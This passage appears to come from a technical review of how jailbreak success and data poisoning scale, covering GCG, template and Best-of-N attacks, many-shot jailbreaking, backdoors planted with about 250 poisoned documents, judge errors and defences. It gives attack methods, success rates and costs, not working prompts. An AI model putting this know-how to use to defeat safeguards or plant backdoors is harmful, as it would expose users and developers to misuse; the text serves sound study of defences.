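More recent experiments measured the compute needed to jailbreak chat models, which most of the Pythia work could not do. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked ten models with 200 harmful requests, making up to ten attempts at each request. They recorded the average compute an attacker had used per request by the time half of the requests had succeeded.

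The table gives the average compute per request, in TFLOP (10^12 FLOP), for GCG and two methods that use less. In one of these, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's refusals. In the other, the attacker puts the request into ready-made templates. "Not reached" means fewer than half of the requests succeeded within ten attempts. Qwen2.5-Instruct is the chat version of Qwen2.5, and Tulu 3 is a chat model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

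| Model | GCG | Rewriting by a second model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, before chat training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
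| Tulu 3, after training on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model is about 15 times bigger than the smallest. Attacking it took 20 times as much compute with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. On log-log axes, the average slope is about 1.1 for GCG and 0.4 for templates. An attacker would choose templates because they need less compute, and size gave little protection against them. Within ten attempts, templates worked on 94 percent of requests to the largest model, compared with 99 percent for the smallest.

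Even the factor of 20 overstates the gain in resistance. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the compute used to run the target model, and a GCG step consists almost entirely of running that model more than a hundred times. Attacking a model 15 times larger would therefore take many times more compute even if the attack succeeded after the same number of steps. Howe and colleagues remove most of this effect for Pythia by dividing by pretraining compute, but the figures in the table include it.

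The absolute figures may also be unreliable. One call to the 8-billion-parameter model that judges each answer takes about 32 TFLOP by the paper's formula, more than many of the totals in the table. The ratios between models are probably more reliable than the totals, though an error in the compute counted for judging would affect them too.

The Tulu 3 rows compare models of the same size at different stages of training. The first stage, in which the model imitates example answers, raised the compute needed for a template attack nearly sixfold, about twice the effect of a 15-fold increase in the size of Qwen2.5. The later stages reversed part of that gain. Training on data that mark one of two answers as better made all three attacks more successful. After training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, template attacks succeeded 90 percent of the time, up from 50 percent after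 the first stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers can lead a model to refuse less often.

Dedicated safety training also had uneven effects. Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, has a version with extra reinforcement learning for safety. The rewriting attack succeeded 75 percent of the time against that version, compared with 98 percent against the original, but GCG succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent. The safety training had used prompts in ordinary language, and GCG produces strings that look nothing like it. The compute needed for a template attack on the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold with the subject of the request, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

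## How attack success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal from a chatbot can ask again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails a hundred times may succeed on the next attempt, and a program can make thousands of attempts cheaply. Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped at ten attempts per request. Researchers who made as many as 10,000 found that the success rate keeps rising along a smooth curve. Elementary probability explains most of the curve's shape, but researchers disagree about how it continues beyond the data, and errors in judging the answers can distort it badly.

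### Ten thousand variations on each request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. A program made random changes to the text of each request, such as capitalizing some letters, and sent the result to a model. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the answer was harmful. This was repeated until GPT-4o flagged an answer or the limit of N attempts was reached, with N as high as 10,000. The program did not use the results of earlier attempts to choose later changes. The researchers then read every flagged answer and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if that information was incomplete.

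The attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was 0.6 percent when each question was asked once in its original wording. It rose to 41 percent with 100 variations of each question and 78 percent with 10,000. For GPT-4o, it was 50 percent with 100 variations and 89 percent with 10,000. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rate of the ordinary chat models, 50 percent with 10,000 variations. The run of 100 variations on GPT-4o cost $9. These models all date from 2024 and their developers have long since replaced them, so the percentages don't describe current models, but later theories of how success grows with the number of attempts still start from these data.

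On Gemini 1.5 Pro, trying 500 random variations of each request succeeded on 24 percent of requests, 3.5 times the rate for sending the original wording 500 times. But when the researchers sent a successful variation again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20 percent of the time. The success of any one attempt therefore depends largely on chance, and the variations help mostly by making the attempts more different from one another.

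### A straight line on log-log axes

Hughes and colleagues fitted the results with

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants for a given model and type of input. The left side is less strange than it looks. When the attack success rate is near 100 percent, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the failure rate. At 95 percent success, for example, it is 0.051. So the formula means that failures die away as a power of the number of attempts, and a plot of −log(ASR) against N on log-log axes is a straight line that slopes downward.

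We can estimate b from the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 100 attempts, −log(0.41) is 0.892, and at 10,000 attempts, −log(0.78) is 0.248. Multiplying N by 100 divides this value by 3.59, so b = log 3.59 / log 100, or about 0.28. If the law held, another factor of 100 would reduce the value to 0.069, or about 93 percent success at a million attempts. Reaching 99 percent would take about a billion attempts.

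According to the paper, the exponent b was similar for many models, while the height of the line varied a great deal. The exponents were only loosely similar, since the same two-point calculation gives 0.39 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's points also curved slightly below the straight line, so attack success grew a little faster than the power law predicts.

To test how well the law forecasts, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rate, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions missed by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were good for models with a low final success rate and consistently too low for models with a high one. One would expect errors in that direction if the true line bends downward.

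### Why the average follows a power law

A power law is surprising because the failures for any single request should disappear much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the average across requests falls more slowly.

Suppose that each attempt at a certain request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that N attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^N, which decays exponentially because each further attempt reduces it by the same fraction. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in Hughes and colleagues' data when they looked at each request separately.

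The attack success rate, however, is an average over requests, and requests differ enormously in p. Take an easy request with p = 0.01 and a hard one with p = 0.0001:

| Attempts | Success on the easy request | Success on the hard request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
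| 100,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the average success rate climbs slowly from 32 to 82 percent, although neither request's own rate climbs slowly. The rate for the easy request has nearly levelled off by the time the rate for the hard one starts to rise noticeably. With many requests spread over a wide range of p, some rates are always starting to rise as others level off, so the average can keep climbing slowly for a long time.

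The exponent b depends on how many very hard requests there are. After N attempts, an attacker has probably succeeded on the requests with p well above 1/N and failed on those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks as a power of the threshold, the failure rate shrinks as the same power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this as a theorem that works in both directions. Write f(p) for the density of requests at success chance p, meaning how thickly requests are packed around that value. If

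f(p) ≈ C · p^(b−1) for p close to 0,

then for large N

−log(ASR) ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

where C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial that here only supplies another constant. Conversely, and under mild conditions, an average that follows this power law must come from a density of this form.

If p were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, b would be 1, and making a threshold ten times smaller would cut the number of requests with p below it to a tenth. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b is 0.28, so the same change would cut the number only by about half. Very resistant requests are therefore common, which is why the last 20 percent or so take so many attempts.

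The same reasoning explains why attack success against Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception and rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to it succeeded within the attempts allowed, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the rise in the average.

The derivation is not specific to safety. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when Pythia models made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. The derivation assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, and one whose account the provider closes after 50 suspicious messages is less likely to.

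### The dispute over the curve beyond the data

Since b reflects the hardest requests, predicting success at a million attempts requires estimating how many requests have a p of around one in a million. Ten thousand attempts are too few to measure this directly, so three papers from 2026 estimate it using different assumptions.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family for quantities between 0 and 1. This gives a power law for the failure rate itself:

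1 − ASR ≈ K · N^(−α)

where α describes how thickly requests are packed near p = 0 and K depends on both parameters of the distribution. A small α means slow progress for the attacker. (The paper states the opposite in one place, but its own formula contradicts that.)

They estimated the distribution from 100 attempts at each HarmBench request and predicted success at 1,000 attempts, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. Taking each request's observed success rate as its true p gave an error of 12.04 points, because this sets p to zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts. A request with p = 0.005 has a 61 percent chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly produce at least one in 1,000.

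The method also shows that a single-attempt test can be misleading. On GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, random text changes succeeded less often than an attack called ADV-LLM when each had one attempt per request. By 15 attempts the text changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for ADV-LLM.

A different curve comes from Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*. They multiply the power law by an exponential term:

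1 − ASR ≈ K · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

When the smallest p of any request is small, the constant μ is about equal to it. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If every request has some minimum chance of success, the exponential term eventually dominates and the attack's failure rate falls quickly. Halder and colleagues found that strong attacks on weaker models created such a minimum. When they used GCG to attack the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, even the safest requests had roughly a 10 percent chance of a harmful answer per attempt. At that rate, 44 attempts would all fail on fewer than 1 percent of requests. Results for a stronger GPT model under attack stayed close to the power law.

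In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) rejects both the fixed exponent and this explanation of the crossover. Biroli attacked five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the input text, and tried each of 400 harmful requests up to 10,000 times. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. The exponent would rise this way if p had a log-normal distribution across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the line on the log-log plot keeps getting steeper.

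Biroli did see an exponential crossover, but attributes it to the limited number of requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has succeeded on all the others, only that request's exponential curve remains. The same happens in the two-request table, where a power law drawn through the averages at 100 and 10,000 attempts predicts 92 percent success at 100,000. The true figure is over 99.9 percent because no harder request is left. Biroli tested the explanation by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. The crossover came later in larger subsets, which is strong evidence that the size of the list caused it in these data.

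The log-normal curve also gave better predictions. Biroli fitted it to 100 variations of each request and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 attempts. On two Qwen2.5 chat models, the typical error was a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. The test was easier than it sounds, because Biroli had collected 300 answers to each variation, or 30,000 per request, more than the 10,000 attempts the curve had to predict.

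The choice of attack may explain part of this disagreement. Biroli's theory covers independent random changes and excludes step-by-step searches such as GCG, which produced the clearest crossover for Halder and colleagues. A strong attack could really give every request a minimum chance of success. Repeating the GCG experiment with increasingly long lists of requests would show whether the crossover moves, as it did for Biroli, or stays in place.

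The formulas agree closely within the measured range and separate slowly beyond it. Fitting each of them to the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives these extrapolations:

| Curve | Success at 1 million attempts | Success at 100 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Power law of Hughes and colleagues | 93% | 98% |
| Beta distribution of Feng and colleagues | 92% | 97% |
| Log-normal distribution of Biroli | 96% | 99.7% |
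| Power law with exponential term of Halder and colleagues | 92% to 100% | 97% to 100% |

The range in the last row is wide because the data can't rule out a small μ. A minimum success chance of one in 100,000 per attempt would hardly show up in the first 10,000 attempts, but attacks would succeed on nearly every request by a million.

For most purposes these differences are minor, because on every curve a persistent attacker gets answers to more than 90 percent of requests. They matter to a developer who cares about the few most dangerous requests. At 100 million attempts, the share of requests still unanswered is about 3 percent with the Beta distribution and 0.3 percent with the log-normal one. HarmBench has too few requests to show which is right, because 0.3 percent of its 159 requests is less than one request.

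### How the judge's errors add up

All of these curves depend on how researchers decide which answers are harmful. Nobody can read 10,000 answers to each of 159 requests, so researchers use software to judge them, and its mistakes add up over repeated attempts. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on 63 percent of requests after 100 attempts each.

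In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model, 100 times each without changing the wording. The share of requests with at least one success depended on the judge, even though the model and settings stayed the same. It was 100 percent with a judge that looks for phrases of refusal, 80 percent with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50 percent with a language model that followed detailed instructions and checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

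One of the researchers read through the answers and estimated the attack success rate at about 42 percent. This was an informal review by one person, based on only 50 requests to one small model. Even so, 42 percent is far above the zero that all three judges reported when the model answered each request once, so repetition did expose harmful answers.

Biroli compared two judges on the same set of answers. Granite Guardian, a small classifier, flagged 4.4 percent of them, and HarmBench's own classifier flagged 0.3 percent. People who reviewed a sample without knowing the labels agreed with 14 percent of Granite Guardian's flags and 79 percent of HarmBench's. Most of the answers that Granite Guardian counted as successful attacks were therefore harmless. The log-normal curve still predicted well with HarmBench's stricter labels, which supports the curve's shape, but its height depended on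 the judge.

False alarms may also have affected the dispute over the crossover. A judge that wrongly flags a small fixed share of all answers gives every request a minimum apparent p, which produces an exponential crossover whatever the model does. On the smaller of Biroli's two Qwen2.5 chat models, the crossover came at about 100 attempts with Granite Guardian's labels but had not appeared by 10,000 with HarmBench's.

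Human review removes false alarms but can also cause successful attacks to be missed. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, the program usually stopped as soon as the judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, although the remaining attempts might have succeeded. The researchers say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high N, so true success rates against those models were probably higher than reported.

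### What a defender gains by lowering p

If a defense cuts p tenfold for every request, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate, because (1 − p/10)^(10N) is almost exactly (1 − p)^N when p is small. The $9 attack on GPT-4o would then cost about $90. This follows from the formula for a single request, so it holds whichever of the competing curves is right.

The same improvement looks much smaller when measured by success rate. On the fitted line for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting every p tenfold would lower success from 78 to about 62 percent at 10,000 attempts, and from 41 to about 18 percent at 100 attempts. When the exponent is low, extra attempts help the attacker less, but lowering p also reduces the success rate less. The drop from 78 to 62 percent therefore understates how much the defense improved.

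Attackers can also raise the chance that each attempt succeeds. When Hughes and colleagues combined the random variations with another attack, the number of attempts needed for 74 percent success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. This 22-fold reduction would more than cancel a tenfold improvement by the defender.

Biroli points out that, for a given typical p, wide variation between requests makes a model weaker against a few attempts and stronger against many. Suppose both requests in the earlier example had p = 0.001, which is halfway between 0.01 and 0.0001 on a logarithmic scale. Average success after 100 attempts would drop from 32 to about 10 percent, but after 10,000 it would rise from 82 to almost 100 percent. A developer who expects determined attackers might therefore accept that mild requests are fairly easy to get through if the most dangerous ones are extremely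 hard. The average success rate doesn't show whether the hard requests are the dangerous ones.

None of these experiments measured what it costs a developer to cut p tenfold. Hughes and colleagues tested circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. After 10,000 attempts, attacks succeeded on 52 percent of requests against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this defense, compared with 94 percent against a closely related model without it. They did not report how much effort the training took.

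### Forecasting rare behaviour in ordinary use

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, but users will send many millions, and one of those may set off a behaviour that never appeared in testing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts rare behaviours using the prompts most likely to produce them. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a given behaviour. The forecast uses the extreme quantiles of these probabilities, the values that only a tiny share of prompts exceed. Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest in a thousand has one in 100,000, and the riskiest in ten thousand has one in 10,000. If the pattern continued, the riskiest prompt in a million would have a one in 100 chance. The developer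 could then expect to see the behaviour soon after release, even though testing had never produced it.

With this method, the danger comes from the prompts with the largest p, whereas the long-run success rate of Best-of-N attacks depends on the requests with the smallest p, which take the most attempts to break. Both forecasts extend a pattern in the tail of a distribution into a region without data, so a bend like the one Biroli found would cause errors in either.

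### Attempts measure the attacker's effort

The exponent of 0.28 describes how attack success changes with N, the number of times someone attacks one finished model. The model's capability and the effort its developer put into safety stay the same along the whole curve. The exponent therefore doesn't measure how safety changes with capability, so it is not the elasticity of the requirement curve.

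Comparing the curves of different models doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the models differ in other ways too. The two Llama models with 94 and 52 percent success are about equally capable and differ mainly in their safety training. Results also vary widely within one model. After 7,200 attempts on GPT-4o, Hughes and colleagues had succeeded with 87 percent of requests sent as text and 56 percent of those sent as pictures of text. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text, and it can't be due to a difference in capability.

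Biroli tested the Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger one was harder to attack. The typical p was about 5 percent for the smaller model and 1 percent for the larger. But Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise separately for each model, to keep the average success rate of single attempts between 1 and 5 percent, so the difference may partly reflect that adjustment. Halder and colleagues' comparison of weaker and stronger models has a similar problem, because the models came from different companies with different safety training.

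The number of attempts could still be used to compare models. An experimenter could give models of increasing capability the same safety training and record how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on half of the requests. If that number halved each time capability doubled, the developer would have to halve p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for every request at each doubling to keep the number from falling. The experimenter would then have to measure how much additional safety training each halving of p takes.

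## Long-prompt attacks and data poisoning across model sizes

Larger models tend to learn a new pattern from fewer examples, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to attack. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. When researchers tried this on models of several sizes, the attack generally needed fewer examples to work on larger models. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in the data that a developer will train on. Researchers also tried this on several model sizes, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same even when the clean data grew more than twentyfold.

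### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. During 2023, the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested how an attacker could exploit this growth. The attack used long invented dialogues in which an assistant complied with requests that a safety-trained model would refuse, followed by a new request.

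On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five examples in the prompt had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make five models from four companies give harmful answers on a test of malevolent personality traits. Examples from many other topics worked about as well as examples that matched the final request, but examples from a single unrelated topic failed.

The results followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

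−log P = C · n^(−α) + K

P is the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, and the left side is an average over requests. C sets the height of the curve, α is the exponent, and K is a floor that stays the same however many examples the attacker adds. The formula resembles the power law for repeated attempts, but here all n examples go into one prompt, where the model can learn from them.

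P refers to one exact wording, so it can be tiny even when the model would readily comply in other words. Researchers can therefore use it to see a trend long before the attack starts to work, but they can't convert it directly into an attack success rate.

### Why the exponent matters more than the height

If K is zero, an attacker needs n = (C/L)^(1/α) examples to bring −log P down to L. The table uses invented values to compare a defense that doubles C with one that halves α.

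| Probability of the harmful answer | Examples needed with C = 8, α = 0.5 | With C doubled to 16 | With α halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% (L = 1) | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 61% (L = 0.5) | 256 | 1,024 | 65,536 |
| 78% (L = 0.25) | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |

Doubling C multiplies the number of examples by four in every row. Halving the exponent α squares that number, so the defense helps more when the attacker wants to be more certain of success. If α were zero, extra examples would not help the attacker.

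Raising C only multiplies the number of examples the attack needs by a fixed factor, so a context window that grows by the same factor cancels the benefit. The increase could still protect a model with a short window, but Anil and colleagues also found that combining the examples with another jailbreak could make the attack work with fewer of them.

### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured the curve during supervised training on example answers and during reinforcement learning. Both raised C without lowering α. They then trained models to respond harmlessly to the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, and tested them with up to 30. C rose again and α hardly changed. If that pattern continues, a long enough prompt will always succeed, but 30 examples is a short range for predicting the effect of several hundred.

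A much simpler defense, which put a warning to the model before and after the user's text, worked better. It cut the attack's success rate on requests involving deception from 61 to 2 percent, even with 205 examples in the prompt. Showing the model 20 refusals first only cut it to 54 percent. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but the researchers left its effect on ordinary answers to future work. If that effect is small, the power law would be of little use for estimating the effort needed to defend a deployed system.

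### Model size and the exponent

In a test that tried to make models in the Claude 2.0 family insult the user, larger models had larger exponents, so the attack needed fewer examples to succeed. Anil and colleagues expect the attack to work better as models grow unless someone finds a remedy that leaves capabilities intact.

Their results for an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, are less uniform. On TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), a single exponent fitted every model size. Larger models started from a better position but didn't learn faster from the prompt. A single exponent did not fit the results on a psychopathy questionnaire, so whether size changes the exponent seems to depend on the task.

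A simplified calculation in the paper shows how a power law can arise. If a model averages what it takes from n examples, the random error in that average shrinks as 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel on average, leaving an effect proportional to the squared error, which shrinks as 1/n. The calculation gives an exponent of 1 at every model size, so it can't explain why larger Claude models learned faster.

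*Many-shot Jailbreaking* tested models that developers have since replaced. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law for a later Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but testing one model isn't enough to determine how the exponent varies with size. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) proposes a different curve, derived from an ideal learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. This curve accurately predicted the behaviour of several models, including on a new set of many-shot jailbreaks. As with repeated attempts, curves that agree over the tested prompt lengths could give different forecasts for much longer prompts.

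### 250 documents

In a poisoning attack, the attacker puts documents where a developer is likely to collect training data, usually on the public web, before the model is trained. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

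Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of training compute, and the rest trained on half or double that. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

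The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes made little difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is, and how many documents an attacker would need if the attack required 0.1 percent.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
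|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, the number of poisoned documents needed would grow in proportion to model size, an elasticity of 1. In the experiments, the threshold was between 100 and 250 documents at each size, so it could have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 2.5 while the models grew 22-fold. The elasticity was therefore near zero, between about −0.3 and 0.3.

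Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution of poisoned examples by clean text. The dilution may also have little effect, because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to train away the model's response to it.

Experiments that used less compute gave similar results for other backdoors. The team resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1 to 5 percent, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) to answer harmful questions after a trigger. They estimate from a fitted formula that 80 percent success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and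 about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, but caution that other formulas would fit the data as well.

Attacks that don't rely on a rare trigger may depend on the poisoned share of the training data rather than the number of poisoned documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favored one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing. They kept the poisoned share fixed for models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, so the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The resulting bias was about the same, particularly at the higher shares. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the largest model should have shown a stronger bias, unless the effect had already reached its limit. Perhaps the share matters here because the web is full of clean text about Boeing and Airbus,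 which competes with the planted claims.

The share of poisoned data also matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share, and both C and a rose with model size. When ε is small, the increase in C adds to the damage while the increase in a reduces it.

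### Screening a growing corpus

A constant number of poisoned documents is harder to find in a larger training set. Suppose clean documents average 1,000 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model then trains on 12 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about one in 48,000. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they are about one in a million. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the larger model's training documents at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any poison.

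A filter must catch at least 60 percent of the 250 poisoned documents to leave no more than 100, the number at which the attack failed. That percentage is the same for any corpus, but false alarms increase with the size of the corpus. If the filter wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, it flags 12,000 for the small model and 260,000 for the large one. Checking them by hand would take 22 times as much work for the large model.

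The compute needed for automated screening is less of a problem. Training compute grows with both parameters and tokens, so it rises about 470-fold between these two models, while the compute needed to run the same filter rises 22-fold. Screening would therefore take up a smaller share of the larger model's compute budget, with an elasticity of about one half relative to training compute. This assumes that the same filter keeps working. The attacker can also plant more documents, though a filter that catches 90 percent of them would raise the number needed from 250 to 2,500, whatever the size of the corpus.

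Ordinary data cleaning removes most planted text, although it wasn't designed to. Graf and colleagues simulated poison in web page comments and estimated that 0.13 percent of attempts would end up in a training corpus. Only 3.4 percent of pages had detectable comments, text extraction kept 72 percent of comments, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims.

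### Size and poisoned fine-tuning data

The experiments with models trained from scratch changed model size and the amount of data together. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, kept the amount of data fixed and varied the model. They fine-tuned each of 24 open models, from eight series and with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned.

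The data-poisoning study scored harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during training. Larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour from the poisoned data on all three datasets. The trend was statistically significant for answering harmful questions and for adopting a political bias, but not for a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code (p = 0.13). On the harmful questions, the score rose by about 0.15 more for a model ten times larger, if the regression uses the natural logarithm.

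Part of that gain may come from greater ability rather than faster learning. The score is higher for specific and convincing answers, so once two models have stopped refusing, the more capable one will usually do better.

Google's Gemma 2 series was an exception to the trend, with larger versions less affected. Without it, the trend is significant on all three datasets by the end of training, but leaving out an exception after seeing the results makes a trend look more regular than it is. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually easy to poison. Earlier evidence was also mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. In another of its tests, however, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters,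 was the least affected.

### How far clean training removes the poison

The training that developers do after pretraining can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

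Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. The researchers had taught a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. They then trained it on German questions with English answers, and about 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero. This training doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a real developer might not.

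*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that poison survives later safety training. The study's results from simulated safety training suggest the opposite, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not test realistic safety training.

It is unsettled whether poison is easier or harder to remove from larger models. After the same clean fine-tuning, the smallest model tested by Graf and colleagues kept about 40 percent of its planted bias, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. But Hubinger and colleagues, whose work Souly and colleagues review, found that backdoors were more likely to persist in large models. The two results may not conflict, because Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning and used far larger models than Graf and colleagues did.

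### Learning from few examples

Both attacks exploit a model's ability to learn from the text it is given, which developers want. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law on six tests unrelated to safety, including trivia and logic questions, where examples in the prompt help a model give better answers. If the attack works by the same mechanism, weakening that mechanism would also make the model worse at learning a task from a user's examples. Similarly, a model that needs fewer documents to learn a rare fact may need fewer to learn a backdoor.

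The same ability can help the defender, since 100 corrective examples removed most of a backdoor from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Much depends on whether the developer or the attacker provides the last examples. When pretraining data is poisoned, the developer can still provide them by training the model again before release. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker's examples arrive after training has ended, so the developer has to rely on defenses that work while the model is running, such as a warning or a limit on prompt length.

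## When attacker and target, or overseer and overseen, differ in capability

Most of the experiments so far varied the target model and kept the attacker the same. But attackers can use language models to write jailbreaks, and those models keep improving too. An attack's success may therefore depend less on the target's capability than on the gap between target and attacker. A similar gap exists in oversight, where a developer relies on a weaker but trusted model to check a stronger one. The gap matters a great deal for attacks, while oversight depends on both the gap and the kind of task.

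### Attack success and the capability gap

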